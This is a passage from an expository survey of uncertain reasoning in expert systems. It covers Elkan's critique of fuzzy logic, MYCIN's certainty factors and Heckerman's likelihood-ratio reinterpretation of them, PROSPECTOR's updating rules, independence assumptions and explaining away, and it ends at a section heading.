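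The number attached to "tall" is a degree of truth, since we know the facts and the word partly fits them. The number attached to "alive" is a degree of belief in a sentence that is either true or false, when we do not know which. Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, argued that degrees of truth for vague statements may be truth-functional, but that degrees of belief in definite statements cannot be truth-functional for every connective. They also examined a calculus of belief that was almost truth-functional and found that it could express too little. Dubois (2001), in *Possibility Theory, Probability Theory and Multiple-Valued Logics*, blamed the long controversy on confusion between the two kinds of degree. The probability theorist Bruno de Finetti had already drawn this distinction in the 1930s.

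Replacing probability with another measure of belief does not avoid the problem. In Zadeh's possibility theory, a person who knows nothing about John Doe's fate gives "alive" a possibility of 1 and "dead" a possibility of 1. "Alive and alive" also has a possibility of 1, but "alive and dead" has 0. Dubois, Prade and Smets noted that each measure of belief is truth-functional for some connectives only:

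- Probability is truth-functional for "not".
- Possibility is truth-functional for "or", because the possibility of "A or B" is the larger of the two possibilities.
- Necessity, which is 1 minus the possibility of the sentence's negation, is truth-functional for "and", because the necessity of "A and B" is the smaller of the two necessities.

The same problem arises without numbers. If it is unknown whether John Doe is alive or dead, then "he is alive" and "he is dead" are both unknown. "He is alive or he is dead" is nevertheless known to be true, while "he is alive or he is alive" is still unknown. A table of rules cannot give both results, because it has only one entry for "unknown or unknown". *On degrees of truth, partial ignorance and contradiction* concludes more generally that ignorance is not an extra truth value alongside true and false.

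Elkan doubted that the distinction between truth and belief was well defined. The degree to which 1.80 metres is tall might, for example, be the probability that people would call someone of that height tall. This interpretation is reasonable, but it does not justify using the minimum for "A and B". It turns a vague statement about height into a definite one about what a speaker would say, much as Van Horn had suggested. Even if half of speakers would call a man tall and the other half not tall, hardly any would call him both.

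Truth-functional rules may not suit vague statements either. Suppose the twins Tom and Tim are both 1.75 metres tall, and each is tall to degree .5. Taking the minimum gives "Tom is tall and Tim is not" the value .5, although the twins do not differ in any way that could make the sentence even partly true. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejected Elkan's paradox but thought that fuzzy logicians still had to justify using their logic for vagueness and uncertainty.

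So Elkan's theorem shows that people who use fuzzy logic must give up some familiar equivalences, though it does not refute fuzzy logic as an account of vague statements. Losing these equivalences is a practical drawback. Elkan thought that an engineer compiling a knowledge base might use the equivalence in his theorem without noticing, and would then change the program's numbers by rewriting a rule. Some rewriting is safe, but an engineer has to know which changes are. Berenji, another of the critics, mentioned that engineers turn "if A, then if B then C" into "if A and B, then C" to speed up a program. If "if A then B" means "not A or B", the minimum and maximum give both versions the same value.

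The theorem is a more serious problem when a program applies fuzzy rules to degrees of belief. An organism either is a streptococcus or is not, however unsure the doctor is, so the example of the borderline tall person cannot justify MYCIN's use of the minimum. The theorem is less of a problem for fuzzy controllers, which adjust machines such as cameras and gearboxes. A heating controller might measure a room at 22 degrees and class it as warm to degree .6, which is a degree of truth. Dubois, Prade and Smets described one widely used control method as interpolation between rules, which has nothing to do with uncertainty.

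One of Elkan's examples was less successful than his theorem. The evidence that a melon is red inside has strength .5, the evidence that it is green outside has strength .8, and a watermelon is defined as a melon that is both. Taking the minimum gives "watermelon" a strength of .5. Elkan thought it should be higher, because the two features reinforce each other as evidence. Dubois, Prade and Smets pointed out that a probabilist would not accept a higher number either, since a conjunction is never more probable than its parts. Green skin can make red flesh more probable, but then the number for red flesh should be higher than .5. Garcia suggested that an engineer who wanted the features to count separately could write two rules, one from each feature to "watermelon".

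### Exactly what the result rules out

The coin proof applies to any purely numeric mechanism that treats its numbers as probabilities and has truth-functional connectives. It does not rule out multiplying probabilities when the sentences are known to be independent, or reporting a range instead of a single value. A program can also attach more information than a probability to each sentence, such as the set of possible worlds in which the sentence is true, which was Bundy's solution.

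Cox's product rule is compatible with the proof too, because it uses the probability of B given A instead of the probability of B alone. If the coin landed heads, P has probability 1 and "not P" has probability 0. Multiplying each by 1/2, the probability of P, gives the correct values of 1/2 for "P and P" and 0 for "P and not P".

The proof also assumes classical logic, in which "P and not P" is impossible. Belnap-Dunn logic treats the evidence for a sentence and the evidence against it separately, so a sentence can have both kinds or neither. *Two-layered logics for probabilities and belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2024) describes a version of probability for this logic in which the value of "A and B" depends only on the values of A and B. Other versions lack this property. This approach is little help to a doctor who wants to know whether an organism is a streptococcus, because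 the answer must be either yes or no.

A program can still use only numbers and obey the laws of probability exactly if it attaches the numbers to whole combinations of facts instead of to separate sentences. A joint distribution does this. The four counts in the table of 1,000 organisms become the probabilities .16, .04, .08 and .72, and "streptococcus or grows in chains" has probability .16 + .04 + .08, or .28. However, the table grows exponentially with the number of facts.

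## Combining several pieces of evidence for one hypothesis

A complete joint distribution would also show how strongly several findings together support a hypothesis. MYCIN had no such distribution, only a certainty factor for each rule and a formula for combining the factors when separate rules reached the same conclusion.

### How MYCIN merged certainty factors

Heckerman explained the formula with a story about a burglar alarm. Dr Watson telephones his neighbour Mr Holmes to say that an alarm is sounding at Holmes's house. Watson is fond of practical jokes, so the rule from "Watson calls" to "the alarm is sounding" has a certainty factor of only .5. Another neighbour, Mrs Gibbons, is far more reliable, and the rule from her call to the same conclusion has a factor of .9. If x and y are the two factors, MYCIN merges them as follows:

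- If both are positive, the result is x + y - xy.
- If both are negative, the result is x + y + xy.
- If they have opposite signs, the result is (x + y) / (1 - m), where m is the smaller of the two when their signs are ignored.

If both neighbours report the alarm, the combined factor is .5 + .9 - .45, or .95. Shortliffe and Buchanan thought of a positive factor as the share of the remaining disbelief that a piece of evidence removes. Watson's call removes half of the disbelief, and Mrs Gibbons's call removes nine-tenths of what is left, leaving .05.

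The line for opposite signs replaced an earlier method, which kept separate totals for and against a hypothesis and subtracted the second from the first. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that eight or nine supporting rules could bring the total in favour to about .999, but a single opposing rule of strength .8 then cut the result to .199. MYCIN disregarded values below .2, so one rule could make it drop a hypothesis that nearly all the evidence supported. The revised formula, which Bill van Melle introduced in about 1977, gives .995 in this case.

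### A change in belief, not a probability

Shortliffe and Buchanan defined the certainty factor by how far the evidence moves the probability of a hypothesis, as a share of the distance it could have moved:

CF = [p(H|E) - p(H)] / [1 - p(H)] if E makes H more probable

CF = [p(H|E) - p(H)] / p(H) if E makes H less probable

Evidence that raises a probability from .2 to .6 has a factor of .5, because it covers half the distance from .2 to 1. Evidence that raises a probability from .8 to .9 also has a factor of .5. The final probability depends on the starting probability as well as the factor, so Holmes cannot conclude from a factor of .95 that his alarm is 95% likely to be sounding.

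MYCIN used certainty factors to rank hypotheses. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, Adams showed that this can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from .8 to .9 and of another from .2 to .8. The first is still more probable, but its certainty factor is .5 and the second's is .75. A better measure of change would not help, because the evidence did raise the second hypothesis more. To rank the two correctly, a program also needs their initial probabilities.

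Adams noted that the problem would disappear if all hypotheses started with the same probability. MYCIN's builders had a similar but partial defence. When many organisms are possible, each starts with a small probability, so its certainty factor is close to the probability itself. But they admitted using the same factors for yes-or-no questions, where one answer must start at .5 or more. They also granted that the factors would be open to doubt if MYCIN had needed to pick a single best diagnosis instead of a group of leading ones.

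*A Comparative Analysis of the Empirical Validity of Two Rule Based Belief Languages* cites later research which found that certainty factors and Bayesian updating rank hypotheses in the same order under certain independence assumptions. But independence between findings cannot be enough by itself, because Adams's reversal can occur with only one body of evidence.

Adams also looked for assumptions that would justify MYCIN's formulas, and managed to derive many of them from probability theory. The derivation requires findings to be independent in the population as a whole as well as within a narrower group, such as the patients who have the disease. If findings are independent in both of these groups, then:

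p(H|E1 and E2) = p(H|E1) × p(H|E2) / p(H)

This severely limits the numbers that an expert can supply. Suppose a disease has a probability of 1/11, and one finding has a certainty factor of .7. That finding raises the probability to 8/11. Another finding can then multiply it by 11/8 at most, since no probability can exceed 1. By itself, this second finding could raise the probability only from 1/11 to 1/8, so its certainty factor could be no more than .0375. (Adams gave the limit as .035.) If the first finding proved the disease, no independent finding could have any diagnostic value.

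MYCIN did not enforce this limit, so an expert could have entered .7 for both findings. But the limit depends on the assumption that findings are independent in the whole population, which is implausible for two symptoms of one disease. People with the disease tend to have both symptoms, and people without it tend to have neither. Adams acknowledged that most researchers assumed independence only within each of these groups.

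### Heckerman's new definition

*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 2013; first published in 1986) also uses independence within the two groups, those with and without the disease, to repair the model. It begins with the contradiction that Horvitz and colleagues also described: the order of the evidence affects the answer under the original definition, but not under MYCIN's formula. In Heckerman's example, a hypothesis that starts at a probability of .4 ends at .41 if a finding with a factor of .7 comes before one with a factor of -.5, and at .76 if it comes after. Heckerman traced this to an asymmetry in the definition, which measures increases against the distance to 1 and decreases against the distance to 0.

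The builders had wanted the formula to have several sensible properties. For example, the order and grouping of the evidence should make no difference, and a factor of 0 should leave the other factors unchanged. Heckerman kept these properties and threw out the definition. He then proved that any measure of change that has them, and that depends only on the probabilities before and after the evidence, must be a rescaled version of the likelihood ratio. Infinitely many scales would do. If L is the likelihood ratio, this one reproduces MYCIN's formula exactly:

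CF = (L - 1) / L if L is at least 1

CF = L - 1 if L is less than 1

The formula for two positive factors follows from Bayes' theorem in a few steps. Suppose two findings have likelihood ratios L1 and L2, both at least 1, and are conditionally independent given H and given "not H". Bayes' theorem then multiplies the odds on H by L1 × L2. If x and y are the two certainty factors, the new definition makes 1/L1 equal to 1 - x, and 1/L2 equal to 1 - y. The factor for both findings together is therefore:

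1 - 1/(L1 × L2) = 1 - (1 - x)(1 - y) = x + y - xy

The same substitution yields van Melle's formula for factors with opposite signs. In the case that had caused trouble, the factor .999 stands for a ratio of 1,000 and -.8 for a ratio of 1/5. Multiplying the ratios gives 200, which converts back to a factor of .995. Van Melle had changed the formula to stop the program from making bad inferences, and the change happened to make it agree with Bayes' theorem.

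Under the new definition, Watson's .5 means a likelihood ratio of 2 and Mrs Gibbons's .9 means a ratio of 10. Together they make 20, or a factor of .95. The effect on the probability depends on where it starts:

| Certainty factor | Likelihood ratio | Probability if it starts at .01 | Probability if it starts at .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .5 | 2 | .02 | .67 |
| .9 | 10 | .09 | .91 |
| .95 | 20 | .17 | .95 |
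| .99 | 100 | .50 | .99 |

If the chance that the alarm was sounding was 1% before the two calls, the calls raise it to about 17%. Under the original definition, the same factor of .95 would have raised it to about 95%.

The difference matters because the builders' early questions to experts included, as Heckerman reports, "Given E how strongly do you believe in H?", which most people would answer with a probability. Suppose nine out of ten patients with some finding have a disease that affects 1% of all patients, and a doctor therefore answers .9. The likelihood ratio is 891, and the correct factor is about .999. A program that takes .9 as the factor would use a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise the probability of the disease only to .09.

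*Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014) identifies the same confusion in INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program for internal medicine. Its experts rated from 0 to 5 how strongly a finding should suggest a disease. A rating of 3 meant that the disease was the most common cause of the finding, but not the overwhelming one. This is close to a probability, but the program added the ratings as if each measured a change in belief.

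Adding does make sense if change is measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The philosopher Charles Peirce proposed this measure in 1878 and called it the "weight of evidence" because independent pieces of evidence then add up like weights on a scale. Heckerman also suggested a clearer way to question experts, which is to ask them how probable the evidence would make the hypothesis if its starting probability were 1/2. An answer of 2/3 means a likelihood ratio of 2, which is a factor of .5 on MYCIN's scale.

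### When a rule can keep its number

MYCIN's builders wanted to add rules one at a time without reconsidering the old ones. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, which dates from 1986, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) pointed out that this goal combines two properties. A system has syntactic modularity if an engineer can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others, and semantic modularity if the others also remain correct. Rules of logic have both properties.

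To define semantic modularity for certainty factors, Heckerman and Horvitz let the factor depend on whatever other evidence, e, the program already has. A set of rules is semantically modular if, for every hypothesis H, every finding E and any such e:

CF(H, E, given e) = CF(H, E)

They reported a proof that this holds for several findings about one hypothesis if and only if the findings are conditionally independent given H and given "not H". Independence is enough because the certainty factor depends on the likelihood ratio, and if e changes neither p(E|H) nor p(E|not H), it cannot change their ratio.

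Conversely, if the likelihood ratios never change, the percentages they are computed from cannot change either, as long as the finding bears on the hypothesis at all. One ratio is not enough to fix the percentages. If 80% of streptococci and 10% of other organisms grow in chains, the likelihood ratio is 8, but 40% and 5% would also give 8. However, not growing in chains is evidence too, and its ratio must also stay the same. That ratio is 20/90, or about .22, for 80% and 10%, but 60/95, or about .63, for 40% and 5%. Only one pair of percentages fits both ratios.

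Heckerman and Horvitz illustrated the point with two urns. Urn 1 contains one white ball and two black ones, and urn 2 contains two white balls and one black. Someone holds one of the urns without knowing which, and both are equally likely. The person draws balls one at a time without putting them back. The problem is to choose the factor for the rule "if the ball is black, conclude that this is urn 1".

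A black ball on the first draw has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 divided by 1/3, or 2, and a factor of .5. A second black ball has a factor of 1, because urn 2 had only one black ball, so this must be urn 1. MYCIN would merge two factors of .5 into .75, although the correct combined factor is 1. If the person puts each ball back before drawing again, the draws become conditionally independent, every black ball has a factor of .5, and .75 is correct for two of them.

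Even this fails when there is a third urn. Suppose that urn 1 holds equal numbers of black and white balls, urn 2 holds only white balls, and urn 3 holds only black ones. The three urns are equally likely, and the person puts each ball back after drawing it. A ball drawn from urn 1 is black half the time. If the urn is not urn 1, urns 2 and 3 are equally likely, so the chance of a black ball is also one half. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so a black ball has a factor of 0 for urn 1.

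But if the person has already drawn a white ball, urn 3 is impossible. That leaves urns 1 and 2, and urn 2 has no black balls, so a black ball now proves that this is urn 1. The factor for the same rule has gone from 0 to 1. A white ball by itself also has a factor of 0 for urn 1, so MYCIN's formula would combine the two draws into 0 when the correct factor is 1.

The draws are conditionally independent given any one of the three urns, but not given only that the urn is not urn 1. It could then be urn 2 or urn 3, and each draw changes the relative probabilities of those two.

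### More than two hypotheses

The three urns are an example of a general result. PROSPECTOR's designers, Richard Duda, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson, had assumed that findings are conditionally independent given a hypothesis and given its negation. In 1981 Pednault, Zucker and Muresan concluded that if this assumption holds for every member of a set of three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, no evidence can change any of their probabilities. Clark Glymour found a counterexample, but it was a special case in which one finding proved one of the hypotheses.

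Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, showed that updating is possible under these assumptions, but that for each hypothesis, at most one finding can change its probability.

The proof starts with two findings, E1 and E2. The independence assumptions give one equation for each hypothesis. Adding up the equations for all n hypotheses gives:

(n - 2) × p(E1 and E2) = (n - 2) × p(E1) × p(E2)

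When there are only two hypotheses, both sides are zero, so the equation implies nothing about the findings. When there are three or more, the findings must be independent even before anyone knows which hypothesis is true. But two findings that both favour H cannot be independent, because seeing one makes H more probable, which makes the other finding more probable. The same argument applies if either finding counts against H. So at least one finding must have no effect on the probability of H.

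Johnson gave an example with four equally likely hypotheses, which could be four organisms, A to D. The table shows the probability of each finding for each organism:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of E1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of E2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Observing E1 lowers the probability of A from 1/4 to 1/6 and raises that of B to 1/3, while C and D stay at 1/4. Observing E2 as well changes only the probabilities of C and D. MYCIN was meant to combine several clues in support of one organism, which a program restricted to evidence like this could never do.

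Real evidence usually breaks the assumption about negations. Johnson considered two instruments that measure the same quantity with independent errors, such as two thermometers in a tank of water. If we know the water is at 20 degrees, one thermometer's reading doesn't help us predict the other's. But if we know only that the water is *not* at 20 degrees, the readings are still closely related, because both depend on the true temperature, which we don't know.

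Johnson's advice was to assume independence given each hypothesis and to drop the assumption about negations. This works for the three urns. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2, 1 and 0 for urns 1, 2 and 3, and the probability of drawing a black ball is 1/2, 0 and 1. Multiplying the two probabilities for each urn gives 1/4, 0 and 0, so the method correctly makes urn 1 certain. But it has to update all the hypotheses together, so it cannot give each rule a single number that applies to one hypothesis regardless of its rivals.

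"Idiot Bayes" uses the same method, and MYCIN's builders had wanted to escape its independence assumptions. Heckerman pointed out that MYCIN's formula requires even more independence, and that with more than two hypotheses the extra requirement is essentially impossible to meet. This affects MYCIN's main task, since an organism has many possible identities and only one is correct. *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which Shortliffe himself later wrote with Heckerman, sets out the model's limitations and recommends replacing it with belief networks, which represent dependencies in a graph.

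### Counting the same evidence more than once

Overlapping findings can cause errors even when a question has only two possible answers. Under MYCIN's formula, many weak rules soon add up to near certainty. Ten rules with a certainty factor of .3 each give a total of .97. This is correct if the ten findings are conditionally independent, because ten likelihood ratios of about 1.4 multiply to about 35. If they are ten descriptions of the same symptom, the total should stay at .3.

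MYCIN's rule format made this kind of overlap more likely. A premise could not have "or" as its main connective, so the builders encouraged experts to split a rule that needed one into several rules. Suppose an expert believes that fever, chills or sweating is evidence of an infection, with a factor of .4 however many of the three are present. Split into three rules, this belief gives a patient with all three symptoms a factor of .78. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges the flaw and says that it would have been easy to correct, but that the builders never saw a clear need.

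In *The Certainty Factor Model and its Basis in Probability Theory*, Van der Gaag noticed a similar ambiguity in the original description of the model. Shortliffe and Buchanan used the same symbol for one rule with two conditions and for two rules with one condition each, and seemed to assume that the two were equivalent. But an expert who considers two findings together can account for any overlap between them, whereas the formula uses only the two separate numbers.

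Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, used the Chernobyl disaster as an example. Radio, television and a newspaper all report that thousands of people have died. Together the reports are very persuasive, until we learn that all three came from the same telephone interview. Henrion argued that probabilistic schemes seemed to be the best way to handle dependent evidence like this.

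Some invented figures show how large the error can be. Suppose that the claim had a probability of .01 beforehand, and that each report has a likelihood ratio of 10 when taken by itself, which is a certainty factor of .9. MYCIN's formula merges the three factors into .999. The correct probability depends on where the reports came from:

| Where the reports came from | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that thousands died |
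|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 1,000 | .91 |
| One interview for radio and television, a separate source for the newspaper | 100 | .50 |
| One interview for all three | 10 | .09 |

The three rules and their factors are identical in every row, so MYCIN would calculate .999 each time.

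## Passing belief along a chain of rules

Most expert systems reach a conclusion in several steps, using the conclusion of one rule as the premise of the next. For example, the phone calls to Mr Holmes make it more likely that his alarm is sounding, and a sounding alarm makes a burglary more likely. A program therefore needs a formula for passing belief from one rule to the next, as well as one for merging rules that share a conclusion.

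### Multiplying certainty factors

MYCIN passed belief along a chain of rules by multiplying their certainty factors. The calls from Dr Watson and Mrs Gibbons together give "the alarm is sounding" a certainty factor of .95. Heckerman gives the rule "if the alarm is sounding, there has been a burglary" a factor of .99, so the calls support burglary with a factor of .95 × .99, or .94. If a rule's premise had several conditions, MYCIN multiplied the rule's factor by the smallest of the conditions' factors.

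Multiplication assumes that the two ends of the chain are conditionally independent, both given the middle proposition and given its negation. In this example, once Holmes knows whether the alarm is sounding, he should learn nothing more about burglary from the calls. The assumption would fail if Watson had also seen a stranger climbing through a window.

Heckerman points out that the chain avoids a mistake of idiot Bayes by putting the alarm between the burglary and the calls. Even if Holmes knows that a burglar has been in the house, a call from Watson makes a call from Mrs Gibbons more likely, because the same alarm prompts both. Idiot Bayes would treat the calls as independent given burglary.

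Multiplication can still give the wrong answer when the independence assumption holds. Suppose the alarm sounds with probability q if there is a burglary and r if there is not, and the calls have a likelihood ratio of L for the alarm. Their likelihood ratio for burglary is then:

[L × q + (1 - q)] / [L × r + (1 - r)]

Watson's call alone has a ratio of 2. If a burglary always sounds the alarm and r is .01, the ratio for burglary is 2/1.01, which converts to a factor of .495 under Heckerman's revised definition. MYCIN gets exactly the same result by multiplying .5 by .99. If the alarm is faulty and q and r are both half as large, the correct factor for Watson's call falls to .33. MYCIN would still calculate .495, because q/r is still 100 and the rule from alarm to burglary therefore keeps its factor of .99. Heckerman describes multiplication as a close approximation to probability, which is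 fair for strong evidence. With both calls and the faulty alarm, the correct factor is .90 and MYCIN's is .94.

Chains can also branch and rejoin. *A Conceptual Model for Inexact Reasoning in Rule-Based Systems* (van der Gaag, 1989) shows how the certainty-factor model reduces a network of rules to one number. It first turns the network into a tree by drawing a second copy of any finding that reaches the conclusion by two routes. MYCIN's formulas then merge the two routes as if they started from different findings. In *INFERNO*, a study of the methods then in use, Quinlan (1982) judged such overlaps to be usual in practical networks.

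### How PROSPECTOR handled uncertain evidence

PROSPECTOR used a method closer to Bayes' theorem. Its designers, Duda, Hart and Nilsson, wanted some of the rigour of probability theory in fields that lacked adequate statistics, where experts had to supply the numbers (*Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, 1976). They knew that these numbers were usually inconsistent with one another, and modified the method to allow for this.

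Each rule "if E then H" had two likelihood ratios. The program multiplied the odds on H by one ratio if E was true and by the other if E was false. Each proposition also had a prior probability, its probability before the program received any evidence about the case.

In an invented example, a rule links stained rock at the surface to copper underground. Copper has a prior probability of .2, or odds of 1/4. Stained rock has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the odds to 1, a probability of .5. Unstained rock has a likelihood ratio of 4/9, which lowers the odds to 1/9, a probability of .1.

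A geologist may be unsure whether the rock is stained, or "the rock is stained" may itself be the uncertain conclusion of an earlier rule. If staining now has a probability of .75, the probability of copper should be a weighted average of the two results:

.75 × .5 + .25 × .1 = .4

This step needs the same kind of independence as MYCIN's multiplication. Whatever made staining more probable must bear on copper only through the staining.

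The two ratios and the prior of H determine the prior of E, so an expert who supplies all four numbers will almost always supply an inconsistent set. Suppose the expert gives staining a prior probability of .5. Before anyone has looked at the site, the weighted average gives copper a probability of .3, although the expert said .2. The only prior for staining that fits the other numbers is .25.

Such an inconsistency can reverse the effect of evidence. Suppose a blurred photograph lowers the probability of staining from .5 to .4. Copper should now be less probable, but the weighted average is .26, higher than the expert's .2.

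PROSPECTOR avoided this by interpolation. It kept copper's probability at .1 when staining was certainly absent and at .5 when staining was certainly present. It also added a third fixed point, where copper stayed at its prior of .2 if staining was still at its prior of .5. The program drew straight lines between these points. A staining probability of .75 is halfway from .5 to 1, so copper's probability is halfway from .2 to .5, or .35.

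| Current probability of staining | Copper, by weighted average | Copper, by PROSPECTOR's interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .10 | .10 |
| .4 | .26 | .18 |
| .5 | .30 | .20 |
| .75 | .40 | .35 |
| 1 | .50 | .50 |

Evidence now always moves the probability of copper in the right direction, but the expert's four numbers still contradict each other, and the program's output doesn't show the contradiction. Quinlan called the interpolation "a way of living with inconsistency". Duda and his colleagues had discussed several ways to interpolate. Quinlan thought the choice between them seemed a matter of taste, and that nobody knew how it affected conclusions at the end of a long chain.

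If several rules support copper, the program first works out the effect of each one separately. A probability of .35 means odds of 7/13, about 2.15 times the prior odds of 1/4, so the rule's effective likelihood ratio is about 2.15. If another finding is certain and has a likelihood ratio of 4, the program multiplies 1/4 by 2.15 and by 4 to get odds of 2.15, or a probability of .68. The program can then use this probability as the uncertain evidence for the next rule in the chain.

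The geologist's answer can be ambiguous. A geologist who answers ".75" might mean that staining now has a probability of .75, all things considered, or that the photograph favours staining by 3 to 1, leaving the program to take account of the prior. In the second case, if the prior was .25, the photograph would raise the probability of staining only to .5. Later work by Pan and others separates uncertainty about an event from uncertainty about a report of it, and uses a different updating rule for each.

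### How large the errors were

*Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I*, a 1986 paper (Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues, 2013), measured the errors that remain when every number in a PROSPECTOR network is correct. The researchers had a computer generate 800 small networks, each with two findings and one conclusion, and compared PROSPECTOR's answers with ones calculated from the complete joint distribution. Many of the random networks contained odd patterns, such as two findings that supported the conclusion separately but counted against it together. PROSPECTOR's error on these networks often exceeded .5. The researchers excluded these networks as outside the program's scope, which left 139.

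On those 139 networks, PROSPECTOR's average error was only .014 when the findings were independent of each other and .022 when they were not. But the largest error in each network averaged .055 with independent findings and .083 with dependent ones. Errors also grew with the strength of the evidence.

In one example, thought to resemble parts of real PROSPECTOR networks, the conclusion has a prior probability of .05. The two findings are independent and rare, with priors of .01 and .02. The conclusion's probability rises to .6 if the first finding is known to be true, .7 if the second is, and .95 if both are. If the probability of each finding rises only to .5, PROSPECTOR's formulas give the conclusion a probability of about .84, but the correct figure is about .57.

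### The dispute over independence

In 1982 Quinlan accepted the supposed proof by Pednault, Zucker and Muresan that PROSPECTOR's independence assumptions make all evidence useless when there are three or more rival hypotheses. The people who built the networks presumably knew which evidence was relevant, so Quinlan concluded that the independence assumption must be false.

Glymour (1985), in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating*, traced the error in the proof to a theorem that Pednault and colleagues had borrowed from another researcher. According to this theorem, if findings are independent both overall and given each hypothesis, none of them has any bearing on any hypothesis. The theorem's original derivation contained an algebraic mistake.

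Glymour's counterexample has three equally likely hypotheses, for example that Ann, Bob or Carol is the one guilty suspect. One finding is that a coin lands heads, which has probability 1/2 whoever is guilty. The other is the result of a test that is positive if Ann is guilty and negative otherwise. The toss and the test are independent given any one suspect's guilt, and also given any one suspect's innocence. Yet a positive test raises the probability that Ann is guilty from 1/3 to 1.

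The example shows that PROSPECTOR's assumptions allow a program to learn by eliminating hypotheses. Glymour still agreed with Pednault and colleagues that the assumptions were too strong. He added that PROSPECTOR also used ad hoc updating rules, so his result did not show how well the program worked in practice.

Johnson, who settled the mathematical question, noted that Duda and his colleagues had made the assumptions for a single hypothesis and its negation. The mistake was to apply them to each of several rival hypotheses. A designer can avoid this by replacing the rival propositions with one variable that has several values, a suggestion of Pearl's that Quinlan mentioned. For example, "Ann did it", "Bob did it" and "Carol did it" would become three values of the variable "culprit". The findings then have to be independent only given each value.

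### Two principles that logical rules obey

A correct treatment of rivals still leaves a problem with chains. Semantic modularity, as Heckerman and Horvitz defined it, requires a rule to keep its strength whatever else the program knows. In his later account, Heckerman follows Pearl in dividing modularity into two principles:

- Detachment: a rule applies however its premise was established.
- Locality: a rule applies whatever else is known.

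Logical rules obey both. For example, if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect. This conclusion holds whether a surveyor measured the lines or read about them in a book, and no further fact about them can change it.

MYCIN applied the same principles to uncertain rules. Jin Kim and Judea Pearl invented a story about Mr Holmes's alarm that shows why this fails. After hearing from his neighbours, Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off the alarm. He then hears on the radio that there has been one. This should reassure him, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm.

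Heckerman represents the new information with two more rules, one from the newscast to an earthquake with a factor of .9998 and one from an earthquake to the alarm with a factor of .95. Multiplying along the chain from newscast to earthquake to alarm to burglary gives .94, so a report of an earthquake becomes strong evidence of a burglary. If the neighbours have called as well, MYCIN's formulas combine the two sources of support for the alarm. The factor for burglary rises from .94 to .99 when Holmes hears the news, although his belief in a burglary should fall.

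### Explaining away

Some simple probabilities show how far it should fall. Suppose that on any night there is a .01 chance of a burglary and a .01 chance of an earthquake, and that the two are independent. Either one always sounds the alarm, and nothing else does. On average, 10,000 nights would divide up like this:

| | Burglary | No burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 1 | 99 |
| No earthquake | 99 | 9,801 |

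The alarm sounds on 199 of these nights, and a burglary occurs on 100 of them. So when Holmes learns that the alarm is sounding, the probability of a burglary rises from .01 to about .50. But only one of the 100 nights with an earthquake also has a burglary, so if Holmes confirms that there has been an earthquake, the probability of a burglary returns to .01.

This is called explaining away. Confirming one cause of an observed effect lowers belief in another cause. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent, but they become dependent once Holmes knows the alarm has gone off. MYCIN's multiplication assumes that they remain independent given the alarm, which is false here.

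The rule from alarm to burglary is correct when Holmes knows only about the alarm. The alarm is 100 times as likely to sound on a night with a burglary as on a night without one, which converts to a factor of .99, the figure Heckerman used. Once an earthquake is confirmed, the alarm is certain to sound whether or not there is a burglary, so the correct factor is 0.

Why Holmes believes the alarm went off therefore matters, which violates detachment. Pearl distinguished diagnostic inferences, which run from an effect to its cause, from predictive ones, which run from a cause to its effect. Holmes can pass support for the alarm on to burglary if it comes from a telephone call, which is diagnostic, but should not if it comes from an earthquake, which is predictive. A program that stores only one number for the alarm does not record which kind of support it received.

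### Why another rule does not help

Adding the rule "if there has been an earthquake, there has not been a burglary" is an obvious repair, but in Heckerman's network the rule is too weak to fix the problem. He gives it a factor of -.7. When MYCIN's formula combines this with the .99 that the other rules produce, belief in burglary is .96, still above the .94 it had before the newscast.

A stronger rule would create a different error. Suppose Holmes is abroad and knows nothing about the alarm. News of an earthquake at home should leave the probability of a burglary at .01. The stronger rule would lower it to .003, because a factor of -.7 stands for a likelihood ratio of .3. With the probabilities in the table, the correct factor is -.99 if Holmes knows that the alarm is sounding and 0 if he has heard nothing about it. The strength of the rule therefore depends on what else he knows, which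 violates locality.

To get the right answers, an engineer has to write a separate rule for each combination of observations. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, gave these factors for burglary in a version of the story with one neighbour:

| Neighbour calls | Radio reports an earthquake | Certainty factor for burglary |
|---|---|---|
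| Yes | Yes | .1 |
| Yes | No | .8 |
| No | Yes | -.01 |
| No | No | -.05 |

The earthquake required three more rules. Each extra yes-or-no observation doubles the number of combinations. If the broadcast is garbled and Holmes must work out from ten small clues whether it mentioned an earthquake, the clues and the telephone call together have 2,048 combinations. The rules also no longer mention the alarm, even though the alarm is why the call and the broadcast affect each other's meaning.

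The same problem arises whenever two causes can produce one effect and separate evidence bears on either cause. In another of Heckerman's examples, a car will not start, and the owner suspects a flat battery or an empty tank. The owner then finds that the radio is dead too, which makes a flat battery more likely and an empty tank less likely, even though the radio does not depend on fuel.

Heckerman explains that an uncertain rule summarises exceptions its author has left out, whereas a logical rule has no exceptions. The factor on "if the alarm is sounding, there has been a burglary" is less than 1 partly because earthquakes also sound alarms. When Holmes learns that there has been an earthquake, he is in one of those exceptions, and the summary no longer applies.

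### The direction of the rules

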